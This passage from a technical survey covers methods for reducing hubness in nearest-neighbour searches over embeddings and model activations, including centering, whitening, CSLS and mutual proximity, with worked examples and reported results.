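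Subtracting a single mean from both the queries and the reference vectors can fail completely. Suppose the queries have the mean (5, 0, 0) and the reference vectors have the mean (−5, 0, 0). For the query (5, 1, 0), "ship" at (−5, 1, 0) has a cosine of −0.92 and "oven" at (−5, 0, 3) has −0.84, so "oven" ranks first. If the sets are equally large, their joint mean is zero and subtracting it changes nothing. Subtracting each set's own mean gives a cosine of 1 for "ship" and 0 for "oven", so "ship" ranks first.

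Making the two means equal isn't enough either. Sato and colleagues tested a shift on CLIP that moved both means to their midpoint. Unless that midpoint was zero, the images still shared an offset and some classes kept their bonus. *NeighborRetr* (2025), a method for searching across different types of data, measures a reference vector's centrality by its average cosine similarity with samples of the other type. Calculating this average for each label before and after centering quickly shows which labels still have a bonus.

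Centering in LatentLens would require one mean for the visual tokens and one for each of its eight text layers. It would test whether layer 16's offset was the reason that, in one model, visual tokens from every layer were closest to text from that layer.

### Localized centering

Some hubs are close to the mean of their own neighbourhood but not to the overall mean, so centering barely affects them. *Localized Centering* (Hara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2015) showed this with artificial word-count vectors. With 2,000 documents and 4,000 dimensions, centering reduced the k-skewness from 4.45 to 0.27. With 10,000 documents and 500 dimensions, it reduced the k-skewness only from 5.88 to 5.82. In the second set, how often a document appeared among other documents' nearest neighbours had a correlation of 0.18 with its similarity to the overall mean, but 0.77 with its similarity to the mean of its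 own 20 nearest neighbours.

Their correction therefore subtracts a different amount for each reference vector:

score = x·z − (z·c)^γ

Here c is the mean of the κ nearest neighbours of z, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If κ covers the whole dataset and γ is 1, the ranking is the same as with ordinary centering. Hara and colleagues choose κ to maximize the correlation between the counts and z·c, and γ to minimize the skewness. Neither choice requires labelled data. On the artificial set where centering had failed, localized centering reduced the skewness to 0.33.

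They then classified real documents by their ten nearest neighbours:

| Dataset | Accuracy: cosine | Accuracy: centred | Accuracy: localized | k-skewness: cosine | k-skewness: centred | k-skewness: localized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebKB | 0.753 | 0.756 | 0.761 | 2.64 | 2.85 | 1.13 |
| Reuters-52 | 0.872 | 0.885 | 0.901 | 14.82 | 11.04 | 1.76 |
| TDT2-30 | 0.964 | 0.963 | 0.964 | 3.63 | 3.18 | 0.91 |
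| 20Newsgroups | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.877 | 3.25 | 2.99 | 0.81 |

Localized centering reduced the skewness on all four datasets, but accuracy on TDT2-30 stayed the same. The hubs there probably had the same class as most of the documents that had them as nearest neighbours.

Despite its name, the method is closer to rescaling similarity scores than to centering the vectors. It doesn't move the origin, because no single shift of the vectors would produce these scores. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports that rescaling works better than centering for searches between images and text.

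### Removing the top components

Component removal subtracts the mean and then deletes the D principal components with the most variance:

x′ = (x − μ) − Σ (uᵢ·(x − μ)) uᵢ

The sum runs over the top D components u₁ to u_D, each of length 1. Estimating a few dominant directions takes far less data than estimating the whole covariance matrix, because the variance along those directions is much larger than along the rest.

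In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) proposed subtracting the mean from word vectors and then removing the dominant components. In the five sets they examined, the length of the mean vector was between about a sixth and a half of the average vector length, and a few components accounted for much of the remaining variance. They suggest removing about one component per 100 dimensions, or 3 for 300 dimensions and 41 for 4,096.

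The top two components largely reflected word frequency, which explains why removing them can help. After the correction, the average rank correlation with human similarity ratings over seven datasets rose from 0.607 to 0.617 for Word2Vec and from 0.594 to 0.619 for GloVe, another set of word vectors. GloVe's correlation fell from 0.770 to 0.744 on one dataset, although Mu and Viswanath describe the improvement as consistent.

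Their printed algorithm has a small flaw in its last step, where it projects the original vector x onto the components instead of x − μ. This leaves the same constant vector in every result, so part of the offset can come back. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) prints the same step for vectors from language models. Using the centred vector, as in the formula above, avoids the problem.

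The main risk is deleting something meaningful. Removing top components improved cosine in Parupudi's encoders with a dominant coordinate but slightly harmed it in the others. What a component represents also depends on the sample. Mu and Viswanath note that in a collection of headlines, the top direction may represent what news articles have in common. Before deleting a component, it helps to read the texts at its two extremes. If the explanation should show the subject, a component that separates the first tokens of passages from the last is probably safe to remove, but one that separates recipes from contracts is not.

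### Standardising the coordinates

Standardising subtracts the mean and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

x′ⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

Standardizing 4,096 coordinates requires 8,192 numbers, a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate. If the values are roughly bell-shaped, 1,000 independent activations are enough to estimate each standard deviation to within about 2%.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether it makes cosine agree better with human ratings of word pairs. For each of 1,894 words, they averaged a model's activations over 200 to 500 sentences. They then compared four corrections on every layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet:

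- **Standardising** did best overall, with gains everywhere except in the early layers of BERT.
- **Removing seven components** generally helped but left the agreement poor in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. In RoBERTa, removing only one component worked better. In GPT-2, no number of components made a significant difference.
- **Subtracting the mean alone** helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates also vary enormously.
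- **Comparing the ranks of the coordinates** helped in every layer, though often less than standardising or component removal.

Earlier work had concluded that the last layers represent word meaning poorly. After correction, these layers did about as well as the middle layers or better, so cosine similarity had obscured information that was there. This is good evidence for trying standardisation first on such models. It is less direct evidence about explanations, which usually concern a single activation rather than an average over hundreds of sentences.

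Standardising rescales each coordinate separately, so it can fail to remove a dominant direction that combines several coordinates. In the three-coordinate matrix used earlier to compare the measures of anisotropy, dividing by the standard deviations gives each coordinate a variance of 1 but leaves a correlation of 0.8 between x and y, so the top component's share of the variance falls only from 82% to 60%.

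Massive activations cause a different problem. In the earlier example, one coordinate had an extra 1,000 on the first token of every 128, which gives it a mean of 7.8 and a standard deviation of 88 over all tokens. Subtracting the mean gives ordinary tokens an offset of −7.8 in that coordinate, and dividing by 88 almost erases the differences between them there. Leaving the first tokens out of the sample avoids both effects.

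### Whitening

Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates. The derivation starts from the covariance matrix Σ, which one can write as

Σ = U Λ Uᵀ

The columns of U are the principal components, Uᵀ is U with rows and columns swapped, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the components' variances. The transform takes three steps:

1. Subtract the mean from x.
2. Multiply by Uᵀ, which gives the position of x along each principal component. These positions are uncorrelated, and their covariance matrix is Λ.
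3. Divide each position by the square root of its variance.

In one formula, the whitened vector is

y = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ)

and its covariance matrix is Λ^(−1/2) Λ Λ^(−1/2), the identity matrix. Every direction now has a variance of 1. The dot product of two whitened vectors equals

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

so whitening amounts to using a different dot product on the centred vectors. The variants called PCA, ZCA and Cholesky whitening differ only by a rotation (or reflection) of y, which can't change a cosine or a distance. If all components are kept, the three give the same neighbours.

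To see the effect on a ranking, take centred data with variances of 100 and 1 and no correlation between the two coordinates. The query is (10, 1), and the candidates are a at (10, −1) and b at (2, 1). Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10, so the query becomes (1, 1), a becomes (1, −1) and b becomes (0.2, 1):

| Vectors | Cosine with a | Cosine with b |
|---|---|---|
| Centred only | **0.98** | 0.93 |
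| Whitened | 0.00 | **0.83** |
| Top component removed | −1.00 | **1.00** |

Whether a or b is the better match depends on what the coordinates represent. If the first coordinate is the position in the text and the second distinguishes sailing from tax law, b is better. If the first shows how strongly the text is about sailing and the second is noise, a is better. The covariance matrix is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to choose between them.

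Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, argue that cosine is appropriate only if the directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They present this as a heuristic, and the example shows its weakness: directions with equal variance aren't necessarily equally important. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) proposed essentially the same transform at about the same time, and *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) uses the transform to choose training data.

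Su and colleagues measured the rank correlation between cosine and human similarity ratings for pairs of sentences. These are the results for BERT-base, averaged over six datasets (STS-B and STS-12 to STS-16) and shown separately for a seventh, SICK-R:

| Sentence vectors | Six datasets | SICK-R |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.637 | 0.638 |
| Whitened, statistics from other sentences | 0.683 | 0.636 |
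| Whitened, statistics from the test dataset | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| The same, keeping 256 of 768 components | 0.712 | 0.622 |

Whitening helped a good deal on the six datasets but not on SICK-R. The statistics from the test dataset used no labels, but they used the sentences to be compared, which a researcher explaining new activations won't have in advance, so the second row is more realistic. Keeping only the 256 components with the most variance did not reduce performance here and left the vectors with a third as many dimensions. It also discards the directions that whitening would enlarge most.

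For Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT already trained to compare sentences, the average over the six datasets rose only from 0.750 to 0.772. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, found that whitening improved similarity scores for BERT and LLaMA but not for several fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's embeddings. They suspect that whitening works only before fine-tuning. The Sentence-BERT result is an exception to this, but both studies suggest that whitening helps more when a language model hasn't been fine-tuned.

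### Too few samples and too much noise

The main experiment by Forooghi and colleagues concerned classification. They whitened the sentence vectors of eight models and trained a simple classifier on each of seven datasets. Accuracy fell in 55 of the 56 combinations, and the largest falls were in the models with the most dimensions:

| Dataset | Sentences | BERT, 768 dimensions | LLaMA, 4,096 dimensions |
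|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 3,777 | 86.2% → 82.2% | 90.4% → 60.8% |
| TREC | 5,956 | 86.7% → 83.7% | 90.3% → 60.8% |
| SUBJ | 10,002 | 95.2% → 93.3% | 96.6% → 86.7% |
| MR | 10,664 | 81.0% → 78.8% | 87.1% → 75.9% |

A lack of data probably explains much of LLaMA's loss. If three points in a plane form a triangle, whitening them with their own covariance matrix always makes the triangle equilateral. In general, if there are no more than d + 1 points in d dimensions and none is redundant, whitening along the directions they span puts every point at the same distance from every other, so the nearest neighbours are arbitrary. CR has fewer sentences than LLaMA has dimensions, so it falls within this limit.

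The problem fades only slowly as the sample grows. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction, so that whitening should change nothing. For Gaussian data, random matrix theory gives the range of variances that a sample would show:

| Samples per dimension | Samples for 4,096 dimensions | Estimated variances | Largest false enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,192 | 0.09 to 2.9 | 3.4 times |
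| 10 | 40,960 | 0.47 to 1.7 | 1.5 times |
| 100 | 409,600 | 0.81 to 1.2 | 1.1 times |

Whitening activations with 4,096 dimensions requires estimating a covariance matrix with 8.4 million distinct entries, while standardising them requires estimating 8,192 numbers. Activations from the same passage resemble one another, so a real search needs more activations than it would if they were independent.

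Even a perfect estimate would leave the problem of noise. If a direction has a variance of 0.0001 because it contains only rounding errors, whitening multiplies it by 100 and gives it the same weight as any other. **Shrinkage** limits this by mixing the covariance matrix with one that has equal variance in all directions:

Σ_α = (1 − α) Σ + α v I

Here v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, v is 50.5. With α = 0.1, the two variances become 95.05 and 5.95, so the second coordinate gets less weight than under full whitening:

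| α | Cosine with a | Cosine with b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full whitening) | 0.00 | **0.83** |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | **0.75** |
| 0.2 | **0.85** | 0.78 |
| 1 (centering only) | **0.98** | 0.93 |

The first neighbour changes between α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, so α needs testing on queries with known answers. Ledoit and Wolf's formula calculates α from the data, but it is designed to make the covariance matrix as accurate as possible, which may not give the best neighbours.

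The classification results don't transfer directly to neighbour searches. Whitening with a full set of components is reversible, so a classifier could in principle learn to undo it, given enough data. A neighbour search can't learn which directions to ignore, so noise in those directions may harm it even more.

### Losing real groups

Whitening also weakens differences between groups. In the earlier example of recipes and contracts, with 100 dimensions and group means 10 apart, the average squared distance before whitening is 200 between two recipes and 300 between a recipe and a contract. The separating direction has a variance of 26, so whitening divides coordinates along it by 5.1, and the averages become 198 and 202. Individual squared distances vary by about 28, so a recipe's nearest neighbours will include many contracts.

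Mickus and colleagues show that the conflict is general. Tight groups require small distances between their members, whereas a high IsoScore requires large distances between all points. They tested this by directly adjusting sentence and word vectors for four classification tasks over 1,000 training steps. IsoScore fell as the groups became clearer, with correlations of −0.81 to −0.98. The experiment confirms the geometric argument but doesn't measure performance on new data. Mickus and colleagues suggest that equal variance tends to help when a task needs fine gradations of similarity, because groups cause sudden jumps in the scores. Nearest-neighbour explanations often need to find both the right group and the right item within it.

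Subtracting a separate mean from each group is riskier still. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) sorted activations into clusters, subtracted each cluster's mean and found that the spaces of BERT and RoBERTa became almost isotropic. Doing this to recipes and contracts would give both groups the same mean and completely remove the distinction between them. The correction is much safer if a search first picks the cluster and then looks for neighbours only inside it.

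### Whitening in interpretability

A language model's predictions do not fully determine the geometry of its vocabulary. If we multiply the first coordinate of every unembedding row by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every last-layer activation by 10, the dot products between rows and activations stay the same, and so do the predictions, but the cosines between tokens change. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, therefore looked for a principled way to choose an inner product (a generalised dot product).

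They require the directions of two concepts to be at right angles if either concept can change without the other. For example, a word can change from English to French without changing from male to female. Under the assumption that such concepts are unrelated across a randomly drawn vocabulary word, this condition allows the choice

⟨y, z⟩ = yᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ z

where y and z are differences between unembedding vectors, such as "queen" minus "king", and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of all the unembedding rows. This is the whitened dot product from above. The random draw gives a placeholder such as OPT's "madeupword0000" as much influence as "the", so under-trained tokens can distort the matrix.

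If the unembedding rows are multiplied by Cov(γ)^(−1/2), the activations need to be multiplied by its inverse, Cov(γ)^(1/2). This preserves every dot product between the two sets, so the logit lens still ranks tokens in the same order. Whitening each set with its own covariance matrix would generally change that ranking, and at the last layer the new ranking would no longer match the model's real predictions.

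Researchers also whiten activations before training sparse autoencoders, which learn many directions and rebuild each activation from a few of them. Training penalises squared errors, so high-variance directions normally dominate it. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) reports that whitening made the learned directions more useful for detecting concepts and better at separating them, but made reconstructions slightly less accurate. This suggests that low-variance directions contain useful information. But an autoencoder can learn from many examples which combinations of directions matter, while a neighbour search weights every whitened direction equally.

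### V-LENS

Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, use centering and rescaling to turn activations into pictures. Their method, V-LENS, works on models that process text and generate images. It takes the activation of one word and puts it in place of "thing" in a request such as "a photo of a thing", and the model then generates an image. For the word "animal" in a question about where the biggest land animal lives, the image can show an elephant, although the word "elephant" does not appear in the question.

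The activation comes from layer ℓ and enters the drawing request at layer R, so V-LENS has to adjust it to the statistics of the new layer:

v = μ_R + s_R · Dx / |Dx|, with x = h − μ_ℓ

Here h is the activation, μ_ℓ and μ_R are the two layers' means, and s_R is the typical distance of activations from the mean at layer R. The diagonal matrix D multiplies each coordinate by its standard deviation at layer R and divides it by its standard deviation at layer ℓ. The means come from only 64 passages of plain text, and the standard deviations from those and 40 more. The sample leaves out the first four tokens of each passage, which should exclude most of the massive activations. Braun and colleagues also raise any variance below 1% of the layer's median variance to that level, to avoid dividing nearly constant coordinates by tiny numbers.

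They tested the method on questions that describe an object without naming it, and counted how often the pictures showed the object:

| Version | BAGEL | Show-o2 | SenseNova-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full V-LENS | 10 of 35 | 15 of 30 | 8 of 39 |
| Without rescaling the coordinates | 9 of 35 | 13 of 30 | 7 of 39 |
| Without subtracting the mean of layer ℓ | 0 of 35 | 12 of 30 | 1 of 39 |
| Without adding the mean of layer R | 0 of 35 | 11 of 30 | 1 of 39 |
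| Activation copied unchanged | 10 of 35 | 8 of 30 | 8 of 39 |

Correcting for only one of the two mean vectors did far worse than no correction in BAGEL and SenseNova-U1. The full correction beat an unchanged copy only in Show-o2. Rescaling the coordinates added only one or two successes per model, too few to show a reliable benefit.

V-LENS doesn't list neighbours, and it adds a mean back because the network has to process the result. A neighbour search can leave both the queries and the stored vectors centred at zero. The poor results with only one mean are still a warning for searches across layers, where it is easy to centre the former and forget the latter.

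## Correcting the similarity scores: local scaling, mutual proximity and CSLS

A cosine similarity of 0.62 means little for a label that scores 0.58 with many different activations, but it is unusually high for a label whose best scores are around 0.45. Rescaling methods account for this by lowering the scores of reference vectors that are close to queries in general, without changing the vectors themselves. They measure how close each reference vector usually is using a **bank**, a stored sample of queries. For explanations, the bank consists of activations from the layer of interest.

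### Local scaling

Lihi Zelnik-Manor and Pietro Perona introduced local scaling in 2004 for clustering data in which some groups are denser than others. Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012), in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, tested it as a remedy for hubs. The score for a query x and a reference vector z is

LS(x, z) = exp(−d² / (σₓ σ_z))

where d is the distance between them, σₓ is the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour and σ_z is the same for z. The score is high only if d is small by the standards of both points. Suppose d is 4 for two candidates and σₓ is 5. A hub whose k-th neighbour is 4 away scores exp(−16/20) = 0.45, and a more isolated vector whose k-th neighbour is 8 away scores exp(−16/40) = 0.67.

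A distance to one particular neighbour can be erratic. A close variant, the non-iterative contextual dissimilarity measure (NICDM), uses the average distance μ to the k nearest neighbours instead:

NICDM(x, z) = d / √(μₓ μ_z)

This is a distance, so lower values rank first. In both formulas, the query's scale is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the order of the labels.

### CSLS

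Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, adapted local scaling to searches between two different sets, in their case the words of two languages. Their cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) takes each vector's neighbours from the other set:

CSLS(x, z) = 2 cos(x, z) − r(x) − r(z)

Here r(x) is the average cosine between the query and its K nearest reference vectors, and r(z) is the average cosine between the reference vector and its K nearest queries in the bank. Conneau and colleagues set K to 10 and report essentially the same results with 5 and 50. As *Improving Word Translation via Two-Stage Contrastive Learning* (2022) points out, r(x) is constant for a given query, so a search can ignore it. That leaves three steps:

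1. Compare every reference vector with every activation in the bank.
2. Average the K highest cosines for each reference vector and store the result as r(z).
3. For a new activation, rank the labels by 2 cos(x, z) − r(z).

### Mutual proximity

Schnitzer and colleagues also proposed a method of their own, which turns a distance into a probability. The mutual proximity of x and z is the chance that a randomly drawn point is farther from x than z is, and also farther from z than x is. The empirical version counts such points among the other n − 2 in the dataset:

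MP(x, z) = (number of points j with d(x, j) > d(x, z) and d(z, j) > d(x, z)) / (n − 2)

If there are 1,000 other points and 945 of them meet both conditions, the mutual proximity is 0.945. A hub scores low because many points are closer to it than the query is.

The Gaussian version avoids the counting. It assumes that the distances from each point follow a normal distribution and that the two conditions are independent:

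MP(x, z) = P(X > d) × P(Z > d)

X stands for the distances from x to the other points, and Z for those from z. We then need only a mean and a standard deviation for each point. When queries and reference vectors form separate sets, the natural adaptation is to take X from the reference set and Z from the bank. If we use cosine similarities instead of distances, "less similar" replaces "farther".

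### The two methods on one query

Suppose a query has a cosine of 0.62 with a hub and 0.60 with a more specific item. Their average similarities to their nearest neighbours in the bank are 0.58 and 0.45. Leaving out r(x), CSLS gives

- 2 × 0.62 − 0.58 = 0.66 for the hub, and
- 2 × 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.75 for the specific item,

so the order flips. The hub would have needed a cosine above 0.665 to stay first. Its handicap is half the difference between 0.58 and 0.45.

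Gaussian mutual proximity needs means and standard deviations. Suppose the query's cosines with the reference set have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Suppose also that, across a bank of 100 activations, the hub's cosines have a mean of 0.44 and the specific item's have a mean of 0.31, both with a standard deviation of 0.08. The ten highest of 100 normally distributed values average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the ten highest cosines average about 0.58 for the hub and 0.45 for the specific item, matching the values used for CSLS.

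| | Hub | Specific item |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations above the query's mean | 3.20 | 3.00 |
| Probability from the query's side | 0.9993 | 0.9987 |
| Standard deviations above the item's own mean | 2.25 | 3.63 |
| Probability from the item's side | 0.9878 | 0.9999 |
| Mutual proximity | 0.987 | **0.999** |

Measured from the query, the hub scores slightly better than the specific item. But about 1.2% of activations would be closer to the hub than this query is, compared with roughly 0.01% for the specific item, so mutual proximity also ranks the specific item first.

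### The inverted softmax

A softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In translation, one would normally apply it to the candidate words, and a hub would get a high probability for many different queries. Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, apply it to the queries instead:

score(x, z) = exp(β cos(x, z)) / Σ_b exp(β cos(b, z))

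The sum runs over the queries b in the bank and is large for a hub, which lowers the hub's score. The original formula also has a factor that depends only on x, but this factor doesn't change the ranking. Smith and colleagues summed over 1,500 randomly chosen source words to save time, and chose β by maximising the probability of the correct pairs in a training dictionary.

Taking logarithms shows what β does. Apart from a constant, the ranking is that of

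cos(x, z) − (1/β) log(average of exp(β cos(b, z)))

The inverted softmax correction goes from global to very local as β increases. With β close to zero, the second term is the average cosine between z and the whole bank. If all vectors have length 1, the ranking is then the same as if we subtracted the bank's mean from the query and ranked by dot product, so centering is a special case. With a very large β, only the best match in the bank counts.

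### Querybank normalisation

In *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021) treat CSLS, the inverted softmax and an older rank-based method as versions of one procedure. This procedure compares a bank of sample queries with every reference vector in advance, then uses those similarities to adjust the scores of each new query. They developed it for finding videos, images and sounds from a written description.

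They also noticed that a poorly chosen bank makes results worse than no correction. Their remedy, the dynamic inverted softmax, adds a test:

1. Record which reference vectors are the nearest neighbour of at least one query in the bank.
2. Find the new query's nearest neighbour by plain cosine.
3. If that neighbour is on the list of recorded vectors, rank all candidates by the inverted softmax. Otherwise, keep the plain cosines.

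The correction therefore applies only when the bank has already shown that the top candidate attracts queries.

### When half a correction is too little

In the invented network, "current" had a cosine of 0.99 with every text. Taking the ten texts as the bank gives these scores for the sailing text:

| Token | Cosine | CSLS, K = 10 | Inverted softmax, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "current" | **0.99** | **0.99** | 0.10 |
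| "ship" | 0.80 | 0.89 | **0.45** |
| Each of the nine other subject words | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

CSLS leaves "current" first for all ten texts. It doubles the cosine but subtracts r(z) only once, so it makes only half the correction needed to cancel a uniformly high similarity. Subtracting the whole average, cos(x, z) − r(z), gives 0.09 for "ship", 0 for "current" and −0.01 for the others. Local scaling and NICDM also leave "current" first, because they too apply only part of the correction. Empirical mutual proximity gives "current" a score of zero, because no text is less similar to "current" than the sailing text is.

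Real offsets are rarely this tidy, but the example is a reason to centre the vectors before rescaling the scores. The weight on r(z) is also worth adjusting. In this network, any weight above 0.68 relative to the cosine puts "ship" first, while CSLS effectively uses 0.5.

### Storage and computing time

With separate queries and references, the methods differ mainly in what a search has to keep:

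| Method | Stored for each reference vector | Extra work for a new query |
|---|---|---|
| Local scaling, NICDM | One distance | None |
| CSLS | r(z) | None |
| Inverted softmax | One sum | None, once β is fixed |
| Dynamic inverted softmax | One sum and a yes/no mark | A check of the top neighbour |
| Gaussian mutual proximity | Mean and standard deviation | The query's own mean and standard deviation |
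| Empirical mutual proximity | All cosines with the bank | Ranks from both sides |

Feldbauer and Flexer timed corrections for all pairs of 10,000 vectors on a single processor core. Calculating the Euclidean distances took 26 seconds. After that, NICDM took 3 seconds, local scaling 4, Gaussian mutual proximity 8 and empirical mutual proximity 1,382. The empirical version is slow because it checks every pair against every other point, so it takes about eight times as long when the number of points doubles.

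Gaussian mutual proximity can require even less computation. Schnitzer and colleagues estimated each point's mean and standard deviation from only 30 randomly chosen other points and got similar classification accuracy, although hubness fell less. The labels at the top of a list lie far in the tail of the distribution, where a small error in the standard deviation changes the probability a lot. With 30 samples, that error is typically about 13%, so a few hundred samples are a better choice for explanations.

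### Results on 50 datasets

Feldbauer and Flexer ran the largest comparison, applying 12 methods to 50 datasets of 38 to 6,000 items each, including gene expression, images and text. The datasets' k-skewness ranged from −0.12 to 15.5. They judged whether nearest neighbours were meaningful by how accurately they predicted each item's class.

Local scaling, NICDM and empirical mutual proximity were significantly more accurate than plain Euclidean distance, but only local scaling was also significantly more accurate than cosine. The differences among the best six methods were not significant. DisSimLocal, which subtracts from the squared distance between two points each point's squared distance to the mean of its own neighbours, reduced hubness the most. However, it lowered accuracy on several datasets and increased hubness on two.

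The corrections helped more when the hubs were already strong. Below a skewness of about 1.2, they changed little, though local scaling and mutual proximity did no noticeable harm. Earlier tests by Schnitzer and colleagues on 30 datasets had put the threshold at about 1.4. Their largest gain was on a set of tweets about musicians with a skewness of 14.6, where accuracy with five neighbours rose from 26.6% to 53.0% with NICDM and to 50.8% with mutual proximity.

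A method can reduce hubness without improving the neighbours it finds. One of the 12 methods, which scores two points by how many nearest neighbours they share, clearly reduced hubness but made classification less accurate, probably because a count of shared neighbours discards most of the information in the distances. Across methods, accuracy was more closely related to symmetry, the share of neighbour pairs in which each point is on the other's list (rank correlation 0.72). Local scaling, NICDM and empirical mutual proximity raised symmetry from 50% to 73–75%.

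Localized centering had worked well on four text collections in the study by Hara and colleagues. Here it increased hubness on average, though it improved accuracy on some of the text datasets.

In all of these tests, the queries and their neighbours came from the same set of points, and few of the datasets resemble network activations. The tests are good evidence that rescaling is safe and often useful, but weaker evidence about which rescaling method works best for searching from activations to labels.

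### Sentence embeddings and a problem with duplicates

Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, tested vectors much more like those used in nearest-neighbour explanations. They trained 540 versions of Sentence-BERT, added four publicly available ones, and classified newsgroup posts, news articles and questions by their nearest neighbours.

Their best method combined mutual proximity with a step called f-norm. For each coordinate, f-norm sorts the values of all texts and replaces them with random draws from a standard normal distribution, sorted in the same order. It then scales each vector to length 1. If three texts have the values 2, 900 and 5 in a coordinate, they might get −0.8, 1.1 and 0.2, so an enormous value no longer dominates. These are the results for the four public models on the 20 Newsgroups collection:

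| Model | Error before | Error after | k-skewness before | k-skewness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multi-qa-distilbert-cos-v1 | 31.8% | 28.9% | 7.58 | 1.89 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 32.4% | 30.0% | 11.45 | 1.88 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 29.5% | 27.2% | 11.53 | 1.98 |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | 32.2% | 29.6% | 6.61 | 2.05 |

For the first model, hubness fell by about 75% and errors by about 9%. On the news articles and questions, where the skewness started at about 2, the error rates hardly changed. Among the models that Nielsen and Hansen trained themselves, the combination reduced errors in every case with a skewness above 3. They note that f-norm also reduces the influence of dominant coordinates, so the drop in hubness may not explain the whole gain.

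For one model on the newsgroup posts, mutual proximity alone raised the skewness from 8.79 to 20.98 but lowered the Robin Hood score from 0.35 to 0.20. The Robin Hood score is the share of places in neighbour lists that would have to go to different texts for every text to appear equally often. So the lists had become more even overall, apart from a few extreme hubs.

Those hubs were blank posts. The collection has 268 of them, and before any correction, ten appeared in more than 100 lists each while 252 appeared in none. Each list had ten places, and blank texts presumably all get the same vector, so the same ten copies probably filled the lists of the others. Mutual proximity can't separate identical vectors, but f-norm can, because sorting gives each copy a different rank. After the combined method, every blank post appeared in 4 to 17 lists. In an explanation, spreading the blanks out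 would only put them in more lists. Deleting duplicates and blanks before the search is simpler and leaves the other labels unchanged.

### Translation, images and newer comparisons

The tests of CSLS and the inverted softmax involve two separate sets, like a search from activations to labels. Conneau and colleagues aligned the word vectors of two languages with the help of 5,000 known translations. For 1,500 further words, they then checked how often the nearest of 200,000 foreign words was a correct translation:

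| Direction | Plain cosine | Inverted softmax | CSLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 77.4% | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| English to Russian | 47.0% | 49.5% | 51.7% |
| English to Chinese | 40.6% | 35.7% | 42.7% |
| Chinese to English | 30.2% | 37.5% | 36.7% |
| English to Esperanto | 22.1% | 29.0% | 29.3% |

CSLS beat plain cosine in all of these directions and needed no tuning. The inverted softmax did almost as well in most of them, but it did worse than plain cosine from English to Chinese. In their own tests, Smith and colleagues had found that the inverted softmax raised accuracy from 36.9% to 41.7% from English to Italian, and from 32.2% to 37.3% from Italian to English.

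CSLS doesn't always help. *ADELT* (2023) matches commands between two programming frameworks, PyTorch and Keras, by the similarity of the commands' vectors. Replacing cosine with CSLS made no significant difference from PyTorch to Keras and reduced accuracy from Keras to PyTorch, so the final system uses plain cosine.

More recent work mostly favours CSLS for practical reasons. *MINER* (2026), a method for finding rare objects in images, uses CSLS because the inverted softmax needs a tuned β and mutual proximity usually needs an assumed distribution. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that CSLS matched words better than cosine similarity did.

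Salvy and colleagues compared local scaling, CSLS, NICDM, DisSimLocal and Gaussian mutual proximity with an older method that most studies had ignored. The older method repeats the NICDM correction, recalculating every point's average distance to its neighbours after each round and rescaling again until all the averages are equal. It reduced hubness the most in all 17 combinations of dataset and embedding. Schnitzer and colleagues had dismissed the extra rounds as a lot of computation for very little improvement, but they were worthwhile on these newer embeddings. The comparison ranks methods by how much they reduce hubness, and the shared-neighbour method in the 50-dataset study shows why that should not be the only basis for choosing one.

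The iterative version is still practical for explanations because it calculates one factor for each reference vector in advance. For a new query, each distance only needs to be multiplied by the corresponding factor.

### Which activations belong in the bank

Bogolin and colleagues tested the effect of the bank directly. Their model searched for the video that matched a description and ranked it first 14.9% of the time without correction. They then tried banks of 5,000 descriptions from different sources:

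| Source of the bank | CSLS | Inverted softmax | Dynamic inverted softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 16.8% | 17.1% | 17.0% |
| A similar video dataset | 16.5% | 16.4% | 16.7% |
| Descriptions of films | 13.4% | 11.6% | 14.9% |
| Same dataset, chosen to retrieve few different videos | 14.4% | 12.3% | 14.9% |

The film descriptions retrieved only a small part of the video collection. A bank like this identifies a few videos as hubs but leaves the rest untested, so the correction can miss hubs that attract the real queries. With a bad bank, the dynamic version left most results unchanged, which avoided the damage but also gave no benefit.

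For explanations, the bank should contain activations from the same layer and the same kinds of text as those being explained. As with centering, a sample made only of sailing texts would do harm, because it would give "ship" a high r(z) and so rank it lower for the activations it describes. If users will explain activations from both program code and ordinary prose, the bank needs both.

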